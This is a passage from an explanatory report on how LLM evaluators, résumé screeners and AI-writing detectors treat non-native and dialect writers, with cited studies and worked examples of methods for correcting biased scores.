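Ibrahim and colleagues found no stable penalty for papers from outside Western, rich countries. At equal scores, chairs accepted them slightly more often from 2019 to 2025 and slightly less often in 2026, and the 2026 difference could be due to chance. This does not contradict the lower ratings that Lepp and Smith found, because a comparison at equal scores cannot detect a penalty already in the scores. Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether less prestigious authors had to meet a higher standard. If so, their accepted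 papers should later have been cited more than others, but they were cited less. This doesn't prove that the chairs were fair, because well-known institutions attract citations for reasons other than quality.

At most conferences, LLMs assist human reviewers rather than decide alone. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes an experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a complete ban on LLMs or a rule allowing them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rule, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported a forbidden use, so the two groups differed less than the rules intended. Similar averages could also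 hide a loss for one language group offset by a gain for another.

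## Test results for job screening and AI-writing detection

Past hiring decisions are poor training data for software. To test for discrimination, researchers have often sent employers pairs of applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's identity. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites Quillian and Midtbøen (2021), who found across more than 140 such studies in 30 countries that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. It also cites an experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022) with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

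LLM bias can differ from this pattern. Keita and colleagues filled in 2,484 résumés with names, pronouns, affiliations and other details that suggested a gender and one of six ethnic groups, then asked five LLMs to estimate each applicant's salary. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1.0 to 2.8%, but the gaps between ethnic groups varied more from model to model. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that LLMs favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. An employer therefore can't assume that its software is biased in the same direction as human recruiters or another company's software.

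### Signs of origin on résumés without names

Many employers remove names before screening, but this does little good if the rest of the résumé shows where the applicant comes from, just as an essay can reveal its writer's first language. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this in Singapore, where about 74% of residents are Chinese, 13.5% Malay and 9% Indian. They took 100 real job advertisements, none of which required a particular language, and had an LLM write a résumé for each. They then added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or white man or woman. A Chinese applicant might list "English, Mandarin, Hokkien". The work history and qualifications stayed the same.

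Eighteen LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each version with the same résumé without the added section. Each model judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The table shows the average result for each group.

| Type of job | Chinese | White | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by men | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
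| Mostly done by women | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Neither | 0.648 | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.580 |

All the figures are above 0.5, which suggests that the models preferred a fuller résumé whatever the applicant's background. The evidence of bias is the difference between the groups. Chinese applicants did best in every type of job and Indian applicants came last or tied for last, but the largest gap was only 0.069. When the models instead scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, Malay women did worst.

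The models inferred ethnicity mostly from the languages listed on the résumés. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity from the full résumés with an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 measures correct classification, and its maximum is 1). It did nearly as well when the languages were the only added detail left, but its score fell to 0.13 when the researchers removed those too.

Tan and colleagues then ran a more controlled test of four of the smaller models on 98 of the jobs, adding only the line listing languages. The Chinese version won most often with all four models. Its lead over the least successful version ranged from about 1 extra win per 100 comparisons (0.008) for Mistral Small 3.2 to about 13 (0.133) for GPT-5 mini.

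A single line can therefore change the ranking of otherwise identical résumés, but the change is not always unfair. Mandarin could help an employee in Singapore even if the advertisement doesn't mention it, and a human recruiter might also give it some weight. As with written English, whether a preference for Mandarin is fair depends on the job. The language lists were also not quite equivalent, because one Malay version reads "English, Malay, Jawi". Jawi is a script for writing Malay, so that applicant has one language fewer.

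### Résumés with identical languages

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether deleting the list of languages from résumés would be enough to prevent bias. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. Every version gave English as the only language. The versions differed only in a passage about community involvement, activities and interests. In 30 versions of each résumé, this passage suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, and in the other it suggested none.

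Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. Every model was right every time when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model, so a test that uses only obvious clues would miss large differences between models.

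These clues came from what the applicants did, not from the quality of their English. The result shows that deleting names and languages leaves signs of origin, but not that the models detected non-native phrasing.

Recognising an applicant's background had no detectable effect on screening. When the models scored the résumés from 0 to 100, any shared difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points, and the order of the groups changed from model to model. Most models shortlisted everyone, which is unsurprising because every résumé met all the essential requirements and 80 to 90% of the desirable ones. The study is good evidence against a large penalty for strong candidates, but provides little evidence about borderline ones. Tan and colleagues deliberately gave their applicants small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, which left more room for a preference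 to show. They also studied a different country, tested different models and used the list of languages itself, so the two results are compatible.

Chen and Xiao also show how the design of a test can create an apparent bias. When they had the models compare two résumés and forbade ties, minority applicants appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared. Models forced to choose mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they preferred a neutral extra passage to any that suggested a background. The researchers therefore treat the 0.39 as a product of the test. An employer that must rank candidates without ties should test its software under that rule and show it each pair in both orders.

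Neither résumé study varied the English. Tan and colleagues cite Rao and colleagues (2025), who found that LLMs favoured British interview transcripts over Indian ones and linked the gap to features of the language, not to explicit signs of identity. That is closer to a penalty for a way of speaking than the résumé findings are. But the interviewees gave different answers, so this evidence is weaker than the University of Washington recordings, in which everyone read the same script.

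### The same qualifications presented differently

Equally qualified applicants also differ in how they present their qualifications. Some write paragraphs, others use bullet points, and many now ask a chatbot to polish the text. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much these differences affect the ranking of candidates. They invented six applicants for each of 17 occupations, two well qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They wrote each of the 102 résumés in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, an AI-polished version and one with the layout errors that software makes when it extracts text from a file. An automatic check rejected five of the resulting 510 résumés because the rewriting had altered the facts.

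Each model scored one résumé at a time, and the researchers then compared the scores of pairs of applicants. The table shows how often the stronger applicant scored higher, and how often the result changed when both résumés were in a different form.

| Screening system | Stronger applicant scored higher | Outcome changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
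| Phi-3.5 mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (TF-IDF) | 47.6% | 5.2% |

Even the most accurate model's decision changed in nearly three in ten comparisons. Keyword matching gave much more consistent results, partly because the rewriting kept most of the keywords, but it was a poor way to assess candidates. For Qwen2.5, layout errors changed 47.2% of outcomes and AI polishing changed 40.4%.

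The figures somewhat overstate the practical problem. A move from a tie to a one-point lead counts as a change, which can easily happen in the roughly one-fifth of pairs where the applicants were equally qualified. Chen and Xiao also don't report how often the result changes when the same résumé is scored twice, so some of the changes may come from randomness in the models. All six models are small and date from 2024, and stronger models may be more consistent.

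The study shows that the model's decisions are unstable, but not that they lean in a particular direction. A change in form could correct a wrong decision as easily as cause one, and none of the forms imitated non-native writing. The instability would become a bias if applicants from one country regularly used a form that the model scored lower, for example because a national convention favours long narrative CVs. An employer can check for this by putting its applicants' CVs into a common format and scoring them again.

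### Dialects and national varieties of English

In the experiments on African American English that Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, the models also gave verdicts in invented court cases. They convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and speakers of Standard American English in 62.1%, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. The researchers also ran preliminary tests on Indian English and found a weaker bias against it. The models are now old, and a fictional trial differs greatly from job screening.

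Comparing only two dialects cannot show whether a model reacts to the speaker's race or to the dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada added two varieties from Nigeria, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Speakers of both are mostly Black, but Nigerian Standard English is used in schools and government and has much higher prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes the method, which adapts a 1960s technique in which listeners rated the same speaker using different accents. The researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and had ten open-weight LLMs judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They measured how strongly each model associated the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady", producing over half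 a million observations.

The study found that the models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. In an interview with Smith (2026), published in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah explains that this bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so checking its finished answers would not catch it. Orji attributes any difference between the versions to dialect alone because they have the same meaning. That is convincing if the models understand all four varieties equally well. However, they have probably seen far less Nigerian Pidgin than American English, so some of the differences may come from poor comprehension. The study also concerns housing, and word associations do not show how many people a landlord or an employer using such a model would turn away.

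In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba asked GPT-4 to rate the professionalism of news texts from 1 to 10. GPT-4 rated texts in Nigerian English lower than versions in Standard English, and explained the difference by calling local features informalities or errors. When asked to rewrite the texts, it replaced those features with non-Nigerian ones. Agbeleoba describes the difference in ratings as significant, but the study used only four pairs of texts. Even if the Standard English version had scored higher in all four pairs, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125.

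The comments are more useful than the ratings here because they show which features the model marked as faults. An employer in Lagos that used the same model to rank cover letters could be marking applicants down for writing as the local newspapers do. Most of the evidence on national varieties of English still gives a plausible direction for the bias but no reliable estimate of its size. Testing a few hundred real cover letters, each in one version with local vocabulary and another with British or American equivalents, would provide much of the missing evidence.

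### How a detector reads predictable wording

AI-writing detectors estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They do not score its quality, and most were not trained on teachers' marks or editors' decisions. They can still penalise non-native writers, because some of the features they use to identify machine writing are also common in careful second-language English.

An LLM writes by choosing likely next words, so its text tends to be predictable to another LLM. Many detectors measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds each word easy to predict:

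perplexity = [1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]^(1/n)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to a word after reading the words before it. If the four words of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the perplexity is 2.2. If the writer replaces the two 0.4 words with less expected words that each have a probability of 0.05, it rises to 6.3. A simple detector labels any text with a perplexity below a set threshold as machine-made.

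People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and sentence patterns learned in class. "The weather was very good" is easier to predict than "the weather was glorious", so the first looks more like machine writing. Errors such as "despite of" or a missing article have the opposite effect because they are harder to predict. The writers most at risk of being wrongly flagged are therefore probably those whose English is plain and correct. Running an essay through a grammar checker could raise the risk, since it removes the unpredictable errors and leaves the simple wording.

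Other detectors learn from examples of human and AI writing instead of using a fixed threshold. They can make the same mistake if nearly all the human examples are by native speakers.

### False accusations against non-native writers

Liang and colleagues (2023) made this problem widely known with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven popular detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and were far more accurate on the American ones. With 91 essays, chance could move that average by about ten percentage points, far too little to explain the gap.

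Liang and colleagues also tested whether vocabulary explained the results. When they asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the share labelled as AI-generated fell to about 12%. When they simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from about 5% to more than half. The detectors were thus more likely to flag a student who wrote without help than one who had used ChatGPT to improve the wording. The detectors date from early 2023, so these figures may not apply to products on sale now.

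Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. According to Do (2026) in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, reported a false-positive rate of about 1% when it launched its AI detector. Vanderbilt University had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin the previous year. It calculated that a 1% rate would mean about 750 false accusations and switched the detector off.

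The share of accused students who are innocent depends on the false-positive rate for their group. In a 2026 survey that Do cites, 12% of British undergraduates reported pasting AI text into their essays. Suppose the same share of essays contain pasted AI text and a detector catches 80% of them. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 essays.

| False-positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Genuine essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are genuine |
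|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 9 | 8% |
| 10% | 96 | 88 | 48% |
| 61% | 96 | 537 | 85% |

If a detector's false positive rate were 1% for native speakers and 10% for others, a flag would be fairly strong evidence against a native speaker but could be wrong almost half the time for other students. A marker who sees only the flag cannot tell which case applies.

### Why detector studies disagree

In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built several detectors for GRE essays, using language features from ETS's e-rater and measures of predictability. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and, in contrast to Liang and colleagues' findings, showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

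Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors on short essays that the products may not have been designed for, while Jiang and colleagues built detectors for a single exam, with known questions and a large, carefully chosen sample of essays. A detector built this way can learn how human candidates write in that exam, and doesn't have to rely only on how predictable the text is. Jiang and colleagues' result shows that developers can avoid the bias when they know the task and the writers, but not that a university's detector, which has to handle work as varied as law essays and laboratory reports, avoids it.

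The TOEFL essay writers and the American eighth-graders also differed in age, task and schooling, so first language may not explain all of the gap between them. The rewriting experiment is better evidence that vocabulary matters, because it changed the wording of the same essays.

Some of the disagreement comes from small samples. Do mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments in which the detector produced no false positives. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9% (3 divided by the number of assignments). That is compatible with Turnitin's 1%, and the rate for any small group of non-native writers within the sample could be much higher.

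Do, who runs an education technology company, concluded in August 2026 that no single accuracy figure applies to all detectors, because false-positive rates vary widely with the tool, the sample and the settings, and are highest for students who learned English later. The claim about these students rests heavily on the 2023 figures. The variation between tools is harder to dispute. A developer can reduce false positives by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector then misses more AI text, so two studies of the same product can disagree if they used different settings.

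A university can test its detector on essays it knows students wrote themselves, either under supervision or before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It should count false positives separately for each large language group. About 300 essays from a group, with none flagged, would show with reasonable confidence that the group's false positive rate is below 1%. The university should repeat the test after each vendor update, since an update that helps the detector recognise text from newer AI models may also change how often it flags plain human writing.

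## Reducing the bias and checking that the repair worked

An organisation that finds a penalty in its evaluator can correct the past scores, change the training or adjust the scores the evaluator produces. The past scores are the best place to start, because a penalty left in them will also distort every later check that uses them as the standard.

### Correcting the past scores

The organisation draws a random sample of past work from the affected language group and another from everyone else. Trained raters score both samples again without seeing the old marks, following a written rule on how much the English should count. The estimated penalty is

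penalty = average rise in the group's scores − average rise in everyone else's scores

The subtraction matters because the new raters may be more generous than the old ones. If chance variation between raters has a variance of 0.44, about 680 texts from each group are enough to estimate the penalty to within 0.1 of a point, with 95% confidence. The organisation can then add the estimate to the group's remaining old scores and retrain the model. It needs to know writers' first languages only for the training texts, not for the texts the finished model scores.

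Retraining on new ratings fails when the new raters share the old ones' habits. In the earlier example, past raters took b = 0.5 points from every member of a group, and the model reproduced 64% of that, a gap of 0.32 points. If the new raters still take off 0.1 points, the retrained model will have a gap of 0.06.

Raters can also give separate marks for language and content, which lets a conference ignore the language mark and an English test rely on it. But a rater's dislike of the English can still lower the content mark. In an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, scholars had to rate only scientific quality, and their ratings still tended to be lower for non-standard English. It is safer to give the content raters a corrected copy and the language raters the original.

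Rescoring is expensive, so some researchers correct labels by algorithm instead. In *FAIRLABEL*, Sengamedu and Pham (2023) tested their method on synthetic data with known true labels, and its corrections were right 86.7% of the time, against 71.9% for a simpler model. On public datasets, where nobody knows the true labels, it made outcomes for different groups more equal, but not necessarily more accurate. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) treats each recorded label as a distorted version of an unknown true one, assigned by someone who may be biased but otherwise tries to be accurate. Without new ratings, such methods need an assumption about what fair scores would look like, usually some form of equality between groups. That may suit a conference with no reason to expect weaker papers from Korea, but on an English test, German candidates may really write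 better English than Japanese ones, and the correction could erase that difference.

### Changing the mix of training texts

Adding texts by the affected group does little against unfair labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that introduced unfair labels and a shortage of examples into the same kinds of data. The unfair labels did much more damage, and reduced the share of deserving people in the disadvantaged group whom the model accepted.

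The most direct evidence on the training mix comes from *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study used answers to 21 questions from the California Science Test for eighth-graders. Pupils answered each question in a few words or sentences, and human raters gave 0, 1 or 2 points, mostly for correctness. About 15% of the pupils were English learners. For each question, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on four training sets of equal size: English learners' answers only, other pupils' answers only, a mix in the real proportions, and an even mix of the two groups.

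Six questions had about 30,000 answers from English learners, five had about 1,000 and ten had about 200. (The abstract swaps the first and last of these counts, but the published p-values fit only this order.) For the questions with about 30,000 or 1,000 answers, the training mix made no significant difference to accuracy or to the gap between the two groups' average scores. The table shows the median results for the ten questions with about 200 answers.

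| Training answers | Accuracy | Gap between other pupils and English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, for comparison | – | 0.49 |
| Mix in real proportions | 76.1% | 0.47 |
| Half from each group | 76.4% | 0.37 |
| Other pupils only | 74.3% | 0.43 |
| English learners only | 53.9% | 0.14 |

Training on the half-and-half mix or on the English learners' answers alone shrank the gap significantly. Guo and colleagues consider this a distortion and recommend keeping the natural proportions when data are scarce. The smaller gap is not proof of fairness here, because the model trained only on English learners was wrong nearly half the time. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as it would be if a model gave everybody the same score.

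The reassuring result for larger datasets is weaker than it looks. The study compared the gaps with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with only five questions, so it could not have found a significant difference for the questions with 1,000 answers. The medians for the questions with the most answers are more persuasive, at 0.54 for human raters and 0.52 to 0.55 for the four models. The study also treats the human scores as correct, so it could not detect a penalty that the raters and the models shared.

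Several of the same researchers later found a small bias with a narrower cause. English learners rarely get full marks on this test, so the training data contain hardly any examples of excellent science in their kind of English. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions. The model's scores widened the existing gap between English learners' and other students' shares of full marks. The researchers then added 20 top-scoring answers to each training set, from one of four sources. The table gives the average extra gap over the five questions.

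| Answers added | Extra gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Copies of English learners' top answers | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of those answers | 1.31 |
| New real top answers by English learners | 0.90 |
| Other pupils' top answers, rewritten in English learners' style | 0.67 |

For the last row, GPT-4o rewrote another pupil's top-scoring answer in the style of a real English learner's answer, and a second model discarded versions that did not look authentic. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The rewritten answers may have helped because each kept the original's top mark. Raters never saw the new wording, so they could not penalise it, and the scoring model was trained on examples of such English with full marks. On one question, however, the extra gap grew slightly. The method also assumes that content and style can be separated, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this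 may not hold where language is part of what the test measures.

### Hiding the writer's group from the model

A model passes on a penalty against a group only as far as its inputs reveal who belongs to that group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives this relation for models that screen applications. The builder can therefore try to remove that information, most simply by deleting a feature such as the count of errors in using "a" and "the".

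Deleting a feature improves accuracy only when the unfair part of its weight is larger than the fair part. In the earlier example of an English test, the fair weight for frequent article errors was −0.3 and the model learned −0.7. Keeping the feature leaves an unfair deduction of 0.4, while deleting it removes a fair deduction of 0.3, so deletion is slightly more accurate. Deletion also works only if the remaining features do not carry the same information, and they usually do, as Chen and Xiao found with résumés.

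A stricter approach gives the model only ratings on named criteria, such as whether the data support the conclusion, instead of the text itself. Those ratings can still carry the penalty if the person or LLM that assigns them marks a text down for its English.

Adversarial training leaves the text in place and changes what the model retains from it. A second model tries to guess the writer's group from the scoring model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts a text. The builder trains the scoring model to minimise

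scoring error − λ × the second model's error

where λ sets how much hiding the group counts. The scoring model does best when it scores accurately and the second model can only guess. The danger is that group and skill often go together. If German candidates do write better English on average, a representation that gives no hint of who is German has also lost some of the evidence about who writes well.

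Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, compared this method with two others on about 30,800 essays by native and second-language writers, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1. They defined the gap between the two groups as the difference in scoring error on essays that humans had scored above 0.8.

| Method | Gap on strong essays | Kappa with human scores |
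|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| Extra weight on second-language essays | 0.094 | 0.732 |
| Adversarial training | 0.071 | 0.701 |
| Matched pairs | 0.062 | 0.756 |

In the matched-pairs method, the builder pairs each essay with one from the other group whose human score is within 0.02, and trains the model to represent the two similarly. An essay with a clearly different score serves as a contrast, and the model learns to represent it less similarly. The model can still tell the groups apart after this training. Second-language essays that gained from the repair had longer sentences, averaging 21.8 words compared with 16.2 for all second-language essays. Fan and Yun think the original model had mistaken complex sentences for errors.

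Matching on human scores preserves any penalty in those scores. If raters took 0.05 off second-language essays, matching would pair each one with a slightly worse essay by a native speaker. Many of the second-language essays also came from a separate collection, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same quality in both groups. The repaired model scored everyone about 0.03 too low, which needs a further correction.

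Training on pairs can also make some biases worse. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a model to treat African American English and Standard American English alike. The gap between the dialects shrank for half of the traits they measured but grew for several others, including intelligence and articulation. The repair also worked less well when the model compared the two dialects side by side.

### Adding a fairness penalty to the training objective

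A builder can also leave the inputs alone and make an unequal result costly:

training objective = scoring error + λ × (gap between groups)²

In the running example, minimising this objective gives

gap = 0.32 ÷ (1 + 2.56λ)

The gap stays at 0.32 when λ = 0 and falls to 0.09 when λ = 1. The factor 2.56 comes from how well the marker separates the groups (90% against 10%). The model narrows the gap by putting less weight on the marker, so Finnish and Japanese speakers who omit articles both benefit.

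The formula penalises every gap between groups, so if one group's work really is 0.2 better on average, a large λ will remove that difference too. Penalising only the gap between people with the same human score does not help if the raters were biased, because a model that copies their scores has no such gap. A fairness penalty therefore works best after rescoring, or where there is good reason to expect equal quality.

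### Adjusting the finished scores

A builder's last chance to intervene is after the model has produced its scores. In the running example, adding 0.32 to every member's score closes the average gap without retraining. However, this corrects some members' scores too much and others' too little, because the model did not penalise all members equally.

| Writer | Loss before adjustment | Loss after adjustment |
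|---|---|---|
| Member who omits articles | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Member who uses articles correctly | 0.05 | gains 0.27 |
| Non-member who omits articles | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Non-member who uses articles correctly | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The organisation also needs to know each writer's group when it scores their work, and in some settings the law restricts adjusting scores by group. The size of the adjustment is also hard to get right. Noise in the human scores and broad score bands could account for half or more of the offsets that Gayed found between first languages, in which case adding the full offset back would overcompensate. Correcting e-rater's generous scores in mainland China in the same way would mean deducting points from every candidate there, including those who had memorised nothing.

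An adjustment that treats everyone the same avoids these problems but corrects less. Adding 0.03 to every score would correct the general harshness of Fan and Yun's model but leave the difference between groups unchanged.

### Giving an LLM instructions or a rubric

An organisation that uses an LLM without fine-tuning it can't change the training, so it usually starts by changing the instructions. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, told two open models to judge only whether the content was correct and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. The models then marked 60 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing on a scale of 1 to 10, along with three altered versions of each. Essays with non-native phrasing still lost 1.35 points with Llama 3.3 and 0.90 with Qwen 2.5. Programming answers and most mathematics answers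 lost almost nothing, probably because a correct solution is easy to recognise in any English.

The study had no condition without the instruction, so it shows that the instruction was not enough, but not whether it helped. It used only 20 essays, which the researchers wrote themselves, and it is hard to make an essay informal or unidiomatic without weakening its argument at all. Even with these limits, the loss is too large to ignore.

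Small changes to a prompt's wording can harm marking more than a fairness instruction improves it. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) found in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* that a short preamble telling the model to be a strict grader moved the marks of 14 of 17 open models far from the human marks on two computer science exams. Light fine-tuning on about 3,900 graded answers almost removed the effect. This works well against unstable marking, but it brings back the risk of historical bias because the model learns from past human marks.

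A detailed rubric narrows what the model may consider. For a research paper, the criteria could be whether the sample size is stated and whether the conclusion follows from the data, with none for the quality of the prose. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for LLM judges, reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding tasks when they include irrelevant criteria. Scores can also shift with the order of the criteria or small changes in wording. An organisation should therefore test the exact rubric it will use and test again after any edit.

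### Editing an LLM's internal activations

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that an instruction against discrimination can work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one. The study had LLMs decide which job applicants to interview, using four different instructions against discrimination. In simple tests, the open models' interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points. The same instructions stopped working when the prompts included ordinary details such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. Mistral Small's gap rose to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing only the applicant's race or gender changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision.

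Their alternative edits the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They first averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the point halfway between them is neutral. At every layer, while the model reads an application, the repair computes

edited activation = activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

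If the two groups average 3 and −1 along the direction, the edit moves every application to the midpoint, 1, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the edit, gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using other clues. Scores on a broad knowledge exam, used to measure general ability, fell by between 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3 model.

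This requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial LLMs. Karvonen and Marks tested two races and two genders, but not first language. First language would be harder, because a direction that separates native from second-language writing probably also carries information about clarity and correctness. A direction found for one bias also does not work well on another. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found separate directions for seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a stated author or a claim that most reviewers liked an answer. Subtracting the direction for the cue in question brought scores nearly back to normal, while subtracting one for a different cue had less than half the effect.

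Xu and colleagues present their edits as a way to study the cause of biased scores, not as a repair. They also found that a text's position along the directions predicted whether the judge would mark it down unfairly. On unfamiliar tasks, the prediction scored 0.82 on an accuracy measure (AUC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for an LLM that only read the text. Without changing any scores, an organisation with an open model could use this signal to choose which texts a person should check.

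### Correcting the language of every text before scoring

Software can also rewrite every submission in standard English before the evaluator sees it. This needs no information about the writers and works with any evaluator. Native writers' submissions have to be rewritten too, or the polished style would show which writers are non-native. Human reviewers who see the rewritten text may still hold it against the author, as some at ICLR did when they took "GPT style" as a sign that the author was foreign.

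Uluslu and colleagues found that most signs of a writer's first language survive light correction, so it changes too little. But the more freely software rewrites, the more likely it is to change what the writer meant. If it misreads an ambiguous phrase such as "development of the tone", the reviewer will judge a claim that the writer never made. The writer should therefore approve the corrected version before anyone scores it.

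This remedy doesn't suit a test of English, because it removes the differences that the test is meant to measure. A candidate who omits half their articles will look the same after correction as one who omits none. A freer rewrite also makes the writer look more skilled than they are. The natural-English versions of the Japanese pupils' texts had much longer sentences than the originals, so a program that rewards long sentences would have credited the pupils with the LLM's work. A school can still use a corrected copy to mark the ideas in a history essay, as long as it marks any language component from the original.

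### Why a successful repair can look like a loss of accuracy

Suppose the organisation in the running example tries two of these remedies on the model with the gap of 0.32. It deletes the marker, or it has trained raters rescore the past work and reduce the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1. Within each group, real differences in merit have a variance of 1.00 and chance differences between raters add 0.44, which together give the past scores' standard deviation of 1.2. The features leave 0.65 of the variance in merit unexplained. The model's average squared error is then

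against past scores = 0.65 + 0.44 + error from the penalty

against true merit = 0.65 + error from the penalty

The last term measures how far the model's deduction is from the old raters' deduction in the line for past scores, and from zero in the line for merit. The unrepaired model takes 0.45 off half of the texts and 0.05 off the others, so its penalty error against merit is (0.45² + 0.05²) ÷ 2 = 0.10. Without the marker, the model takes the average penalty, 0.25, off every text. After rescoring, it takes 0.09 off the first half and 0.01 off the others.

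| Model | Gap between groups | Error against past scores | Error against true merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Marker deleted | 0.00 | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| Retrained on rescored work | 0.06 | 1.18 | 0.65 |

When the builder tests against past scores, deletion appears to raise the error by 4% and rescoring by 6%. Against true merit, they reduce the error by 5% and 13%. A model with no penalty would look worst on past scores, with an error of 1.22. If an engineer's paper deserved a 6 and earlier reviewers gave it 5.5, the usual test would count a correct prediction of 6 as an error, because it compares predictions with the reviewers' scores.

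Deleting the marker closes the gap completely but is the less accurate repair, because it leaves everyone's score 0.25 too low. This would matter with a fixed pass mark but not for ranking. The example also assumes that the marker carries no information about quality. If it did, deletion could also raise the error against merit.

The same reversal appears in experiments. *ABCFair* (2024) tested several fairness methods on a dataset about school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones, and the methods that had looked best on the usual test did worse. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) reports a more modest result from simulated decisions. A fair decision rule appeared less beneficial than an unfair one when the researchers used a biased proxy for benefit, but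 by the true measure it did about as well, with much less discrimination. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that if accuracy includes past unfairness, the supposed trade-off is between fairness and unfairness, and is of very little use to a builder.

Some losses of accuracy are real, though, and a builder who blamed every one on biased labels could excuse any bad model. In Fan and Yun's comparison, adversarial training lowered kappa from 0.728 to 0.701, and without fresh ratings nobody can tell whether it removed a penalty or useful evidence. Their matched pairs raised kappa while narrowing the gap. This suggests that part of the bias was the model's own error, because it had been harsher on strong second-language writers than the human raters were, and that correcting this error improved agreement even with the old scores.

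### Checking the repaired system

To tell whether a drop in accuracy is real, the organisation needs a few hundred texts that were not used in the repair, each with new scores from several trained raters. If the repaired model matches the old scores less closely than before but the new scores more closely, the repair has removed a penalty. If it matches both sets less closely, the repair has removed information the model needs to judge the writing.

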